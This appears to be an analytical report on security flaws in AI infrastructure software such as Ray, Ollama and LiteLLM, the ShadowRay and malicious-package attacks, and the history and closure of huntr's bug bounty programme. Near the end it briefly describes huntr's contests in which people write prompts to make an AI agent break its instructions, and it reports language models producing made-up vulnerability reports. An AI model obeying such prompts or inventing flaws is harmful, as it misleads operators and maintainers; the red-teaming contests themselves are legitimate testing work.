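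In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale argued that the dashboard's missing login was neither a vulnerability nor a bug. Ray exists to run whatever code its users send it, so anyone who can reach the dashboard is supposed to be able to run code. The network around the cluster has to keep out everyone the operator doesn't trust. Anyscale also worried that users would rely on a login and neglect the network. It accepted that reasonable people could disagree, however, and promised to add a login later as an extra layer of protection.

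The argument depends on operators keeping Ray on a trusted network. But according to Oligo Security, Ray's own Kubernetes installation guide encouraged people to expose the dashboard, and industry experts Oligo spoke to did not know that the dashboard accepted jobs. A warning in the documentation offers little protection if the installation guide contradicts it.

The dispute also made the flaw harder to detect. Its CVE record carries a "disputed" tag, meaning the CVE Program takes no side. Many vulnerability scanners skip disputed records, and OSV, Google's vulnerability database, at first left this one out. OSV's entry, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), now has a severity vector that gives a score of 9.8, but it lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected. Ray had no built-in login until version 2.52.0, so a scanner that relies on this entry would miss the flaw in every version between 2.8.0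 and 2.52.0.

### ShadowRay

Oligo Security named the flaw ShadowRay because scanners did not show it. The attackers only had to send jobs to open dashboards, and Ray ran them. Some jobs installed cryptocurrency-mining programs, and others opened a connection that let the attackers type commands.

Oligo Security dates the attacks from 5 September 2023, before the CVE record existed, and MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* also gives September. The evidence for that date is weak, because the earliest mining program Oligo noticed dated from 21 February 2024. That program connected to a server that had been accepting connections since September, but the attackers may have been using the server for something else before February.

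Anyscale responded with a free tool that checks whether outsiders can reach Ray's ports. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* warns that a clean result does not guarantee that Ray is unreachable from outside, because a firewall may forward traffic to Ray from a different port.

A second campaign, by different attackers, was under way in November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how the attackers used Ray's own scheduler to start their program on every machine in a cluster. The hijacked machines checked a GitLab repository for new instructions every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the repository on 5 November, and by 10 November the attackers had a new one on GitHub. That one went offline on 17 November, and they replaced it the same day.

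To avoid detection, these attackers limited themselves to about 60% of a machine's processing power, gave their programs the names of ordinary system processes, and hid their use of the graphics processors from Ray's dashboard, which showed 0%. They also shut down other groups' mining programs, so several groups had evidently entered the same servers. Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo Security think a language model wrote some of the attack code, because of its structure and unnecessary comments. This is plausible, although human programmers also write unnecessary comments.

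### A login for Ray, and a record that did not last

Ray 2.52.0 added a login based on a token, a secret that every machine in the cluster shares. The login was off unless the operator turned it on. Ray's *Token Authentication* gave "disabled" as the default, although Anyscale's *Ray security token-based authentication* described the login as "opt-out", which would mean it was on by default.

On 26 November 2025 the security company VulnCheck issued CVE-2025-34351 for that default, then withdrew it six days later. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), MITRE requested the rejection. The stated reasons were that the default was not a vulnerability under the vendor's security model and that the new record conflicted with the disputed one.

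Avoiding a duplicate is sensible, but the other reason is hard to reconcile with the CVE Program's rule that insecure defaults should count as vulnerabilities. That reason allows a vendor to keep a missing login out of the records by declaring that the software belongs on a trusted network. Attackers had been exploiting the missing login in this case for at least 21 months.

Anyscale has since turned on Ray's login by default, starting with version 2.59 for clusters on a single machine and version 2.61 for all clusters, according to Ray's documentation. Operators can still turn it off, in which case Ray logs a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster can run code on it. Network security still matters even with it on, because the login token never expires and an eavesdropper can read it if the connection is not encrypted.

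In August 2026, CISA added a different Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that federal agencies had from 17 to 20 August to fix it or stop using Ray. The recommended fix was to upgrade to version 2.52.0 or later. An organisation that upgraded to exactly 2.52.0 and changed nothing else would have fixed that flaw, but its dashboard would still have had no login.

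### How many servers can strangers reach?

Researchers count exposed servers by connecting to addresses across the internet and noting those whose replies match a particular program. Two companies, Censys and Shodan, do this continuously and let others search the results. A reply shows only that a server is reachable, not that it accepts requests without a key, that it has an unpatched flaw, or that anyone has broken into it.

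SentinelLABS worked with Censys. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack repeated a Shodan search that Cisco's research group Talos had run seven months earlier. The LiteLLM figures come from the Wiz scan.

| Software | Who counted | When | Reachable servers | What else the count shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days in 2025 | 175,108 | About 23,000 appeared again and again; 36% appeared once |
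| Ollama | Cisco Talos, with Shodan | September 2025 | 1,139 | – |
| Ollama | insecurestack, with Shodan | April 2026 | Over 25,000 | About 7,600 were in the EU |
| Ray | Lumelsky and Elbaz, with Shodan | November 2025 | Over 230,000 | Some were decoys; an unstated share was vulnerable or hacked |
| LiteLLM | Wiz | 2026 | About 3,000 | 9.6% accepted a default administrator key or needed none |

The Ollama counts differ so much mainly because they cover different lengths of time. SentinelLABS counted every address that replied at any time in almost ten months, so a home computer whose internet provider gives it a new address every week could be counted dozens of times. The Shodan searches are closer to a snapshot of a single moment, so it is better to compare them with the 23,000 persistent servers.

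The number of exposed Ollama servers may well have grown, but the two Shodan searches are poor evidence of how fast. The count rose 22-fold in seven months. insecurestack accepts that Shodan has become better at recognising Ollama but doubts that this explains the whole increase, though it probably explains most of it. SentinelLABS and Censys had already found about 23,000 persistent servers in 2025, so the first search, which counted 1,139, must have missed nearly all of them.

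The Ray figure is the most alarming, because anyone who can reach a dashboard that has no login can run code. It is also the hardest to interpret, because Lumelsky and Elbaz don't say how many servers were decoys or how many they confirmed as vulnerable. Wiz's scan of LiteLLM has a much smaller total but is more useful, because Wiz tested how many of the servers a stranger could access.

### Are these experiments or production systems?

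Some of the hacked Ray clusters were in production. They held passwords for production databases and Stripe tokens for live payments, which an experiment would not need. Oligo Security adds that AI experts are not security experts. That may explain why these clusters were open, but it is the opinion of a company that sells security software.

The Ollama data fits the explanation less well. More than a third of the servers appeared only once, which looks more like a trial of the program than a business service. By one of SentinelLABS's classifications, 56% were on the networks of telecom companies, which include home internet providers. But about 5,000 servers were online 87% of the time on average, and at least some of those must be doing regular work.

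SentinelLABS also reports that 48% of the servers advertised "tool calling", which means that the model can generate a request to use a tool, such as a file search. The program that sends prompts to Ollama controls whether the tool runs. A stranger who finds such a server can use the model for free, but doesn't necessarily get access to any tools. SentinelLABS's conclusion that these servers can execute code and reach other systems therefore goes too far.

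LiteLLM is a production tool, but it changes as fast as an experimental one. It went from version 1.82.7 on 24 March 2026 to 1.107.0 on 21 October, or about one new minor version every eight days. Mistakes get through at that speed. In September the developers fixed a memory problem but left the fix out of the version they labelled stable two days later, and one customer's gateways then kept crashing. That bug caused an outage, not a break-in, but operators who have had a bad upgrade may put off the next one, even if it fixes a security flaw.

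### Tools inside other products

Many organisations run some of this software without having chosen to install it. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026) warns that Ray can be difficult to find because it is often one Python package among many in an AI environment rather than a separate application. LiteLLM also arrives as a component of agent frameworks and other tools, so an organisation may miss a warning about it because nobody there knows it is installed. Copied code, such as SGLang's, is even harder to find.

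It is hard to say how often this has led to a break-in, because a victim who doesn't know about a component is unlikely to report an attack on it. The clearest example involves a malicious package rather than a flaw.

### The malicious LiteLLM packages of March 2026

On 24 March 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. They were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. Their code searched the host computer for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that looked as if it belonged to LiteLLM.

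Dholakia and Jaffer believe that the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran in their release process. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces it to the campaign in which attackers compromised Trivy on 19 March. The attackers probably used the compromised scanner to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. They then uploaded malicious versions directly to PyPI. The malicious code was never in the project's public source code, so reviewing that source could not have revealed it.

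Anyone who installed LiteLLM with the ordinary command during those 40 minutes without specifying a version, or who installed another tool that depends on it, could have received a malicious version. LiteLLM's official container was safe because its developers had pinned its packages, meaning they had fixed the exact version of each.

OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) puts the number of affected software pipelines (automated processes that build or test software) at 434,000, in an AI-generated summary. If all of them had installed a malicious version while it was available, there would have been nearly 11,000 installations a minute. The figure may instead count pipelines that use LiteLLM and could have been affected.

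The people at risk in this attack were those who upgraded quickly, which is the usual advice for a software flaw. Pinning versions and waiting a few days before installing a new one would have avoided the attack. However, waiting also leaves known flaws unpatched, and attackers tried to exploit one Langflow flaw within 20 hours of its publication. A reasonable compromise is to delay routine upgrades but install security fixes promptly after checking the developers' announcement.

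Checking signatures would not have protected users from the October attack on LiteLLM, because the project's own release system built, signed and published the malicious version. The malicious version also reached the official containers, which had been safe in March.

### Which recorded flaws do attackers use?

huntr had issued 758 CVE records as a CNA by June 2026, and one public tracker found none of them in CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. By then the catalog did include flaws in Langflow and LiteLLM that researchers had reported by other routes.

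CISA has since added more AI tools to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that CISA added another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-9198, in August. *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (Paganini, 2026) describes CVE-2026-64849, an SSRF flaw in MLflow versions before 3.15.0. CISA added flaws in LiteLLM and Starlette on 2 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). MLflow was one of the projects that huntr's researchers examined most closely, so the tracker's count of zero may no longer be correct.

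Finding none of huntr's 758 records in CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* would be less surprising than it sounds, because the catalog is small. A 2025 copy had 1,414 entries, while EPSS covered more than 318,000 CVE records in June 2026. At that rate, about one in 225, the catalog would include three or four of huntr's records. If attackers chose flaws at random, the chance of finding none would be about 3%.

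Two differences probably account for most of the gap. First, the Langflow flaw and the MLflow flaw from August work without a login, so an attacker can try them on every server that a scan finds. Most of the Lunary flaws need an account, and the browser attacks need a victim to open something. Second, attackers prefer software with many exposed servers, and far fewer organisations are likely to run Lunary or ChuanhuChatGPT than Langflow.

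A flaw that is missing from CISA's catalog is not necessarily safe to ignore. CISA listed CVE-2025-62593 almost nine months after a fixed version of Ray became available, and anyone who waited for the listing before updating was exposed that whole time. CISA also requires a clear remedy before it lists a flaw, so ShadowRay was a poor candidate while Ray had no login to turn on, no matter how many servers attackers had taken over.

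## How huntr turned bounty reports into public records, and why it stopped

Most of the 758 CVE records that huntr issued began as private reports from researchers hoping for a bounty. huntr's rules and the decisions of its staff and the software's maintainers determined which of those reports the public saw.

### From all open-source software to AI

Adam Nygate founded huntr in 2020 as a bounty platform for open-source software of any kind. By 2022 it was the world's fifth-largest CNA, according to Protect AI. Protect AI bought huntr in August 2023 and limited it to AI. The first contest after the purchase offered $50,000 and focused on Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running and training models.

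huntr (2023) advised the maintainers of other projects to save their data elsewhere, because they might lose access to it after 30 November that year. For AI projects, huntr said it might multiply a bounty by up to ten if the flaw let someone read or alter a model or its training data. Ordinary web flaws still qualified as long as they affected AI software, and they soon dominated. In Protect AI's *AI Threat Research*, a podcast from 2024, one of the engineers who reviewed huntr's reports estimated that traditional network services and web applications made up 99% of what was on the platform.

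The security company Palo Alto Networks then bought Protect AI, completing the purchase on 22 July 2025, according to the buyer's *Extends AI security leadership with comprehensive protection for the entire AI lifecycle* (2025).

### A report's first 90 days

Suppose a researcher found a missing permission check in Lunary and reported it on 1 March 2025. Under huntr's guidelines from that year, this is what happened next:

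1. The researcher filled in huntr's form, demonstrated that the flaw worked, and explained exactly how they had set up Lunary. Only the researcher, huntr's administrators and the maintainers they contacted could read the report.
2. Lunary's maintainers accepted or rejected it. If they accepted it, the researcher earned a bounty and huntr assigned a CVE number where one applied.
3. If the maintainers did not reply, huntr's staff made the decision within 45 days, by 15 April.
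4. The maintainers repaired the flaw and told huntr which code change contained the repair. Whoever wrote it, a maintainer or the researcher, earned a second bounty.
5. On 30 May, 90 days after the researcher submitted the report, huntr published it along with any CVE record. Maintainers could ask for a reasonable extension.

By default, huntr published reports on a fixed date, even if the flaw had not been repaired. In April 2024, Protect AI listed as unpatched the ChuanhuChatGPT flaw that let model output run as a script, about five months before the release of the version that fixed it. A fixed date puts pressure on slow maintainers and lets users protect themselves before a fix exists, such as by taking a server off the internet. It also gives attackers a tested demonstration of how to exploit an unpatched flaw.

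The 45-day rule meant that maintainers could not keep a flaw secret by ignoring the report. huntr promised that either a maintainer or a member of its staff had approved every CVE record it published, but the records do not show which. Some therefore reflect only the opinions of the finder and huntr. Staff said they would generally respect the wishes of a maintainer who did not want a CVE number, but they could overrule the maintainer if the flaw put many users at serious risk. If the maintainer took no part and the reported flaw had no clear practical effect, staff marked the report as informational.

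It is less clear how much huntr checked reports when maintainers did reply. Under huntr's 2024 *Terms of Service*, the researcher and the maintainer usually handled validation, and huntr would stay out of their disputes. But the two engineers on Protect AI's podcast said they were the first to look at each report, so the terms may describe an older practice.

Those terms also required secrecy. Researchers who posted a flaw elsewhere, or even contacted the maintainers through another channel without permission, lost the bounty. Researchers also permanently assigned their rights in the report to huntr and kept only the right to use it for non-commercial research and teaching.

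### What huntr paid

huntr calculated each bounty separately and showed the researcher the amount in advance. The totals suggest that few people made much money. Protect AI put the earnings of more than 15,000 researchers and maintainers at over $500,000, or about $33 each. Most of them presumably earned nothing and a few earned far more.

The bounty for repairing a flaw was usually 25% of the bounty for finding it, so if the finder earned $1,000, whoever repaired it earned $250. Maintainers could earn the bounty for repairing flaws in their own projects, but huntr didn't pay them for reporting those flaws.

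Researchers had another incentive, because a CVE number is public evidence of skill. Dan McInerney, one of the engineers on the podcast, said CVEs "look phenomenal" on the résumé of someone who wants a job in security. A researcher could therefore benefit from a CVE even if the bounty was small and the flaw hardly mattered to users.

### Flaws that huntr did not pay for

huntr paid only for flaws in projects on its own list, which had a little over a hundred entries in 2024. Protect AI added projects without charging them. A project that was not on the list could have many flaws and no huntr records at all.

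Researchers also had to demonstrate each flaw on a copy of the software that they ran themselves. This rule protected real users from being tested on, but it excluded reports about how organisations set up their servers. For example, a report that someone's LiteLLM gateway accepted the example key from the documentation was out of scope, even though such a gateway is easy to break into.

huntr also rejected some kinds of report outright. It usually marked others as informational unless the maintainers asked it to validate them.

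| Kind of report | Usual result | An example of what this left out |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed secrets and private keys | Rejected | The administrator key, left in a public code repository, that led to the malicious LiteLLM package of October 2026 |
| Weaknesses in build and release systems | Informational | A weakness like the one attackers used to publish malicious LiteLLM packages in March 2026 |
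| No limit on the rate of requests | Informational | Unlimited guesses at a short LocalAI key |
| SSRF that reveals little or nothing to the attacker | Informational | Blind requests to machines on a school's internal network |
| Scripts that do not run automatically | Informational | An uploaded image that harms only someone who opens its address |

Attackers put malicious LiteLLM packages on PyPI in March 2026 and again in October, and both attacks appear to have begun with the kind of problem that huntr did not pay people to report. Excluding such problems was reasonable for a programme about errors in code, but it makes huntr's records a poor guide to how attackers get in.

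huntr did not always apply the list strictly. The LoLLMs image flaw received a CVE number in 2024 although its victim had to open a link. The maintainers may have asked for validation, or huntr may have added the rule later.

Protect AI's advice to newcomers probably shaped the records as well. On the podcast, McInerney recommended starting with projects that had web components, because these were easier to attack, and looking closely at file uploads and downloads. He also told beginners to read the reports on huntr's public page and learn from attacks that had worked. Researchers who followed this advice would find more of the kinds of flaws huntr had already published, even if other kinds were just as common.

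### One finding, many publications

Protect AI's October 2024 list was one of its periodic reports. A May report listed 32 flaws, and another report listed 20. Maintainers had at least 45 days' notice before the October report, and Protect AI marked every flaw in it as fixed.

Most of these flaws were ordinary software errors, so the reports' description of them as "unique security threats" to the tools used to build AI is misleading.

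In May 2024 Protect AI also launched Sightline, a database of flaws in AI software. The company advertised warnings an average of 30 days before a flaw appeared in the NVD. The public version had descriptions of flaws, advice on repairs and templates for scanning a network for vulnerable servers. Paying customers could see repaired flaws an average of 31 days before publication and got the scanning templates sooner.

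This arrangement helps explain why a company would pay for flaws in software it did not make. It also meant that Protect AI's customers learned about some flaws a month before other users. Fixes to open-source software are normally public, so an attacker could study them during that month, while users without a subscription had little reason to update quickly. Huntr's rule was already to publish reports after 90 days, so Sightline may not have delayed anything, but it gave Protect AI a reason not to publish sooner.

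A single flaw could appear on huntr's site, in a CVE record, in Sightline, in a periodic report, and then in news articles and other databases. The SANS Institute's newsletter, for example, lists a ChuanhuChatGPT flaw with links to the code change and huntr's report. Half a dozen pages about the same flaw may all be based on one researcher's account.

### The work that fell to maintainers

Each report created work for a maintainer, who was often a volunteer. Ayala, Ngo and Garcia, in *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2025), studied maintainers who had accepted reports through huntr. In the first survey, 38 of the 51 maintainers had no background in security, and 29 worked on projects without sponsorship or public funding.

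Of the 51 maintainers, 33 said that reviewing reports had improved their project's security, and some interviewees mentioned flaws that had been in their code for as long as ten years. The most common complaint, from 22 maintainers, was spam and low-quality reports.

In a second survey, 90 maintainers rated how serious each problem was. This group included people who had used other bounty programmes. Ayala and colleagues converted the ratings into a value for each problem, so that the chance of a maintainer ranking problem A above problem B is A/(A + B). Researchers' focus on money or CVE numbers, rather than on security, had the highest value at 0.141. Spam had 0.094 and duplicate reports had 0.043:

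Focus on money or CVEs against spam: 0.141 / (0.141 + 0.094) = 60%

Focus on money or CVEs against duplicates: 0.141 / (0.141 + 0.043) = 77%

Maintainers thus disliked the motive somewhat more than the spam, but they did not agree strongly. Pressure to review reports quickly came second, at 0.113. One interviewee wondered whether a researcher who did not get an immediate reply might publish the flaw or exploit it. Three interviewees had dealt with researchers who published before the maintainers approved.

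Of the 17 maintainers interviewed, 11 had received reports with exaggerated severity, and seven had seen attacks that required the attacker to already be an administrator. One described researchers who would "just check off all the maximums", hoping for a larger bounty or a CVE number. Such exaggeration may help explain why huntr scored several Lunary flaws as though the attacker needed no account, although a maintainer or huntr's staff could have corrected those scores.

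Everyone Ayala and colleagues recruited through huntr had accepted at least one report, so the study probably missed maintainers who had only bad experiences with the platform. Most of the projects were also unrelated to AI, because the recruitment covered reports from July 2021 onwards, when huntr still accepted all kinds of software. The surveys and interviews ended in May 2024, before the worst complaints about AI-written reports, so reviewing bounty reports was evidently a burden before language models made it worse.

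### Reports that a language model wrote

In December 2024 Seth Larson, who reviews security reports for several open-source projects, warned of a rise in poor reports describing flaws that a language model had made up, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026). Such a report can look professional, and might name a real function, describe a plausible attack and include code, even though the attack does not work. A maintainer may need hours to establish that there is no flaw, even if the report may have taken only a minute to produce.

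The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, stopped accepting reports from huntr for a similar reason. It had never agreed to use the platform and had looked at huntr's reports only as a courtesy. The foundation's *huntr.com discontinued* complains that "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". It adds that huntr lacked a good programming interface for managing the reports and did not respond when the foundation told it about the decision.

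By then, the foundation writes, people were using language models in some way for most of the reports it received from any source, but huntr's seemed especially careless. The bounty probably explains the difference, since the foundation pays nothing for reports that people send to it directly. The notice contains no figures, so we can't tell how much worse huntr's reports were.

Better figures are available for curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In *The pressure*, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, says the reports curl receives began to change around March 2026, from "AI slop" to what he calls "high quality chaos".

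curl began paying bounties through the platform HackerOne in April 2019. The programme found 87 vulnerabilities and paid researchers over $100,000, or roughly $1,150 for each one. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports had described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 the rate fell below 5%. If checking a report takes two hours, the maintainers' work for each real vulnerability rose from about 13 hours to more than 40.

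Curl ended its bounty on 31 January 2026. According to its new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026), the bounty gave people "too strong incentives" to invent problems. The number of reports fell sharply at first, but Stenberg was not sure why, because curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time.

The relief did not last, and by the middle of 2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025. Most were detailed and much better than before. Halfway through one release cycle, the project had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication. Ending the bounty had removed the reward for false reports, but real ones still took work to handle. Stenberg was spending nearly all his working time on reports, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

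The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid for curl's rewards, ran into the same difficulty. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the programme stopped taking submissions in 2026 because AI was helping people find flaws faster than open-source projects could repair them. Software companies had funded the programme since 2012, and it had paid out more than $1.5 million, with the same split as huntr's usual bounties: 80% for finding flaws and 20% for supporting repairs. After the pause, Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, had to end its rewards because it had no budget of its own.

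AI could in principle write the repairs too, but those would also need checking. In August 2026, researchers at the security company 1Password found that 49.3% of AI-written patches left open at least one existing way to exploit the flaw, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program following 'significant rise'* (2026). Results improved considerably when the model had proper background information. Human developers also leave such gaps, as the repeated repairs to MLflow and Lunary show.

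False reports also remain a problem. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google's reviewers could not keep up with invalid, AI-generated submissions. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme, though it still accepts reports about the supply chain. It has promised an update in early 2027. Hale (2026) explains in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub had already split its bounty programme into a public and a private scheme in July.

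According to HackerOne's figures, reports to curl rose steeply in the year before it ended its bounty, while reports to comparable projects such as Ruby and Rails stayed flat or fell slightly. The reports one project receives are therefore weak evidence about bounty programmes in general.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, tested whether language models could separate valid reports from invalid ones, using 9,942 public HackerOne reports, of which reviewers had rejected 1,400. On the test portion, GPT-5 caught only 28% of the invalid reports. It classified 82% of reports correctly overall, whereas accepting every report would have been right about 86% of the time.

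That result is weak evidence about what is possible now, because GPT-5 is no longer a leading model and Zheng and colleagues gave it only the text of each report. A newer model would have a much better chance of detecting a false report if it installed the software and ran the demonstration, as a careful human reviewer would.

### Why huntr closed the programme

huntr's own explanation does not mention AI-written reports. huntr gave "a major reason" for the change as relieving maintainers of the work of triage, which means sorting reports and deciding which are valid. In huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI*, it added that researchers disliked long waits, duplicate reports, paperwork, and arguments over CVSS scores and payments.

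Apache's complaint and huntr's explanation both concern the work of reviewing reports, so a large number of AI-written reports may well have contributed to the closure. But huntr has not said so, and the maintainers surveyed in 2024 already found reviewing reports hard.

Commercial interest may also have contributed. huntr says it will help strengthen Prisma AIRS, Palo Alto Networks' AI security product. huntr kept its separate bounty programme for model files, and Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* says that findings from huntr's researchers feed the part of the product that scans models. Reports about permission checks in Lunary would be less useful to such a product.

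huntr's replacement for the old programme is a series of contests, which it planned to launch on 12 June 2026. Contestants write prompts that try to make an AI agent, such as a mock stockbroker's assistant, do something its instructions forbid. The agent runs in an isolated environment, and huntr's system detects success automatically and ranks contestants for cash prizes. Nobody has to review a written report, because huntr controls the target and defines what counts as success. But the contests test agents that huntr built, so they will not find the next path traversal in MLflow.

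huntr closed its old programme in stages, accepting no new reports on open-source software after 30 June 2026 and locking all existing ones on 31 July. Reports it had not finished processing by then stayed private and earned no bounty. A report submitted after 16 June had less than the usual 45 days before the lock, so it could have been left undecided if the maintainer did not respond.

Some of the frozen reports probably describe real flaws that nobody has fixed. Under the 2024 terms, researchers could not tell third parties about a flaw until huntr or the project made it public, and huntr's closing announcement does not lift that restriction. huntr keeps the reports private to protect the projects, but this also keeps users from learning about the flaws. Other people may find the same flaws, which is increasingly likely as AI makes searching easier.

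Researchers and maintainers kept access to their old reports until 30 August, and huntr did not guarantee any access after the end of October. It made no separate promise in its announcement about the public report pages, which many CVE records cite as evidence, so those links may stop working.

If a huntr page disappeared, its CVE record would survive because the CVE Program stores it separately. A link to the fix on GitHub should also keep working. But readers would lose the researcher's demonstration and any discussion with the maintainers, which they would need to check whether an attacker really required no account. Other sites have copied some of this material, such as Vulners, which reproduces a huntr report about MLflow's path checks.

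### Where researchers can send reports now

huntr advised maintainers to move to services such as GitHub Security Advisories. GitHub lets a researcher report a flaw privately to a project, whose maintainers can then discuss it, prepare a repair and publish an advisory. This works for far more projects than huntr's list did, and it suits a project with attentive maintainers. But GitHub does not pay a bounty for flaws in other people's projects, and no outside reviewer steps in after 45 days if the maintainers do not answer. A researcher whom Lunary's maintainers ignored would have to find another organisation to assign a CVE number and decide alone when to publish.

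Maintainers have also complained about GitHub's system. curl used it for about a month before returning to HackerOne on 1 March 2026, still without rewards. Stenberg (2026) gives the reasons in *curl security moves again*. GitHub sent the full text of private reports by email, which could leak them. Maintainers could not publish invalid reports, label AI-written ones or discuss a report among themselves without the reporter seeing the discussion. These problems would matter less to a project that receives two reports a year.

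Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, pays for flaws in AI software. The Berlin event in May 2026 offered 13 AI targets, and contestants attempted ten, according to Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). These included LiteLLM, Ollama and the database Chroma, but not Lunary, MLflow or Langflow. Contestants won just under $1.3 million across all categories, more than twice the total Protect AI had reported for huntr, though the largest prizes went to attacks on operating systems, browsers and similar targets.

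The contest covers a few prominent programs in depth. Its organisers turned some entrants away in 2026 because there were too many, and they withhold the details of each flaw until the disclosure period ends. Frequent updates also make some programs unattractive targets, because a new version can break an attack that a contestant has spent weeks preparing. Trend Micro gives Ollama as an example, though one team found two flaws in it. Someone had already reported one of them, but the developers had not fixed it.

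Many AI companies run bounty programmes for their own products. OpenAI's programme, which the platform Bugcrowd manages, covers flaws in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI would not pay for a flaw in LocalAI, which accepts requests in OpenAI's format but is someone else's software.

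## What the reports show about frequency, severity and repair

Of the 34 flaws on Protect AI's October 2024 list, 3 were rated Critical, 18 High and 13 Medium. More than half were in one program, ChuanhuChatGPT. The table sorts the flaws by program, using the titles and version numbers Protect AI gave. ChuanhuChatGPT's entries are easy to recognise because it numbers its versions by date, as in 20240918. Some entries for Lunary and LoLLMs were assigned by version number alone, so the counts in those rows could be off by one or two.

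| Project | Critical | High | Medium | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChuanhuChatGPT | 1 | 12 | 5 | 18 |
| Lunary | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| LocalAI | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| LoLLMs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Others | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| All | 3 | 18 | 13 | 34 |

ChuanhuChatGPT also raises the list's overall severity. Thirteen of its 18 flaws (72%) were High or Critical, compared with 8 of the other 16 (50%).

At least six of the 34 flaws involve file paths or archives, and at least five involve missing permission checks. Others allow malicious scripts, denial of service or the timing attack on LocalAI.

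Even the total of 34 depends on how Protect AI divided the flaws. According to SC Media, a single CVE number, CVE-2024-5982, covers three weaknesses in ChuanhuChatGPT: in file uploads, folder creation and template loading. Protect AI's list seems to have a separate entry for each, so counting CVE numbers would give a smaller total.

ChuanhuChatGPT probably has the most entries because a few researchers examined it closely in the same few months. Popularity does not explain its lead. It had about 15,200 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, whereas LocalAI had more than 24,000 but only three entries.

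The project with the most flaws changed from one list to the next. In September 2024, about 16 of the 20 flaws that Protect AI listed seem to have been in Lunary, judging by their titles and version numbers. Protect AI's July list included flaws in idna and zipp, Python libraries that handle domain names and zip files and are not specific to AI.

About 38% of the flaws on the May 2024 list were Critical (12 of 32, according to SecurityWeek's *Easily Exploitable Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Open Source AI/ML Tools*). The share was 20% in July, 15% in September and 9% in October. This decline does not show that the tools became safer, because each list covered a different mix of projects and had so few flaws that two or three Critical ones change the percentage a lot. Adding the lists together would not give a reliable total, because some flaws may appear twice. For example, the September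 and October lists both have an entry with a score of 5.2 and a fix in version 0.2.9.

Protect AI marked every flaw on its July, September and October lists as fixed. Sixteen of the 18 ChuanhuChatGPT fixes were in releases dated 18 or 19 September, about six weeks before the October list came out. Protect AI worked with maintainers to get flaws fixed before it published, so these lists are weak evidence of how often maintainers fix flaws in general. Protect AI also overstated at least two of the fixes, since LocalAI's fix for the timing attack is off by default and an attacker could get around ChuanhuChatGPT's fix for slow uploads.

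### What 6,427 reports contain

For *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, Ayala and Garcia (2025) collected a much larger sample of 6,427 huntr reports on AI and other software. They presented the results as a conference poster with a short abstract and call the analysis preliminary.

huntr published no complete list of its reports, so Ayala and Garcia wrote a program to copy up to 100 of the most recent ones from each project. For AI software, they used projects that appeared on huntr's public activity page between 30 September 2023 and 25 February 2025, along with those on its bounty list. For comparison, they used other projects with public reports from September 2021 to September 2023, before huntr limited itself to AI. They kept reports that reviewers had marked as spam, informational or not applicable. The poster does not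 say how many of the 6,427 concerned AI.

The limit of 100 reports per project has a useful side effect, because it stops one heavily examined program from dominating the sample as ChuanhuChatGPT dominated the October list. The five most common types of flaw in AI projects were:

| Type of flaw | CWE number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | CWE-22 | 11.3% |
| Improper access control | CWE-284 | 7.6% |
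| Denial of service | CWE-400 | 5.9% |
| Operating-system command injection | CWE-78 | 5.5% |
| Stored cross-site scripting | CWE-79 | 4.2% |

Together these make up only about a third of the flaws. The ranking also depends on how CWE divides errors. A missing permission check may be filed under improper access control, missing authorization (CWE-862) or the separate number for IDOR flaws. If Ayala and Garcia had combined these categories, access control might have come first.

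The types of flaw reported on huntr do not match OWASP's list of the top ten security risks in machine learning. That list is mostly about attacks on models, such as tampering with training data, while huntr's researchers were mostly testing web software.

### Why the AI reports look more severe

In Ayala and Garcia's sample, 72% of the AI flaws were rated High or Critical. They compare this with 24.6% for all flaws in the NVD in 2022, but the comparison is probably unfair. Their NVD figures have no separate Critical level, which suggests they come from CVSS version 2, an older system that often gives lower scores.

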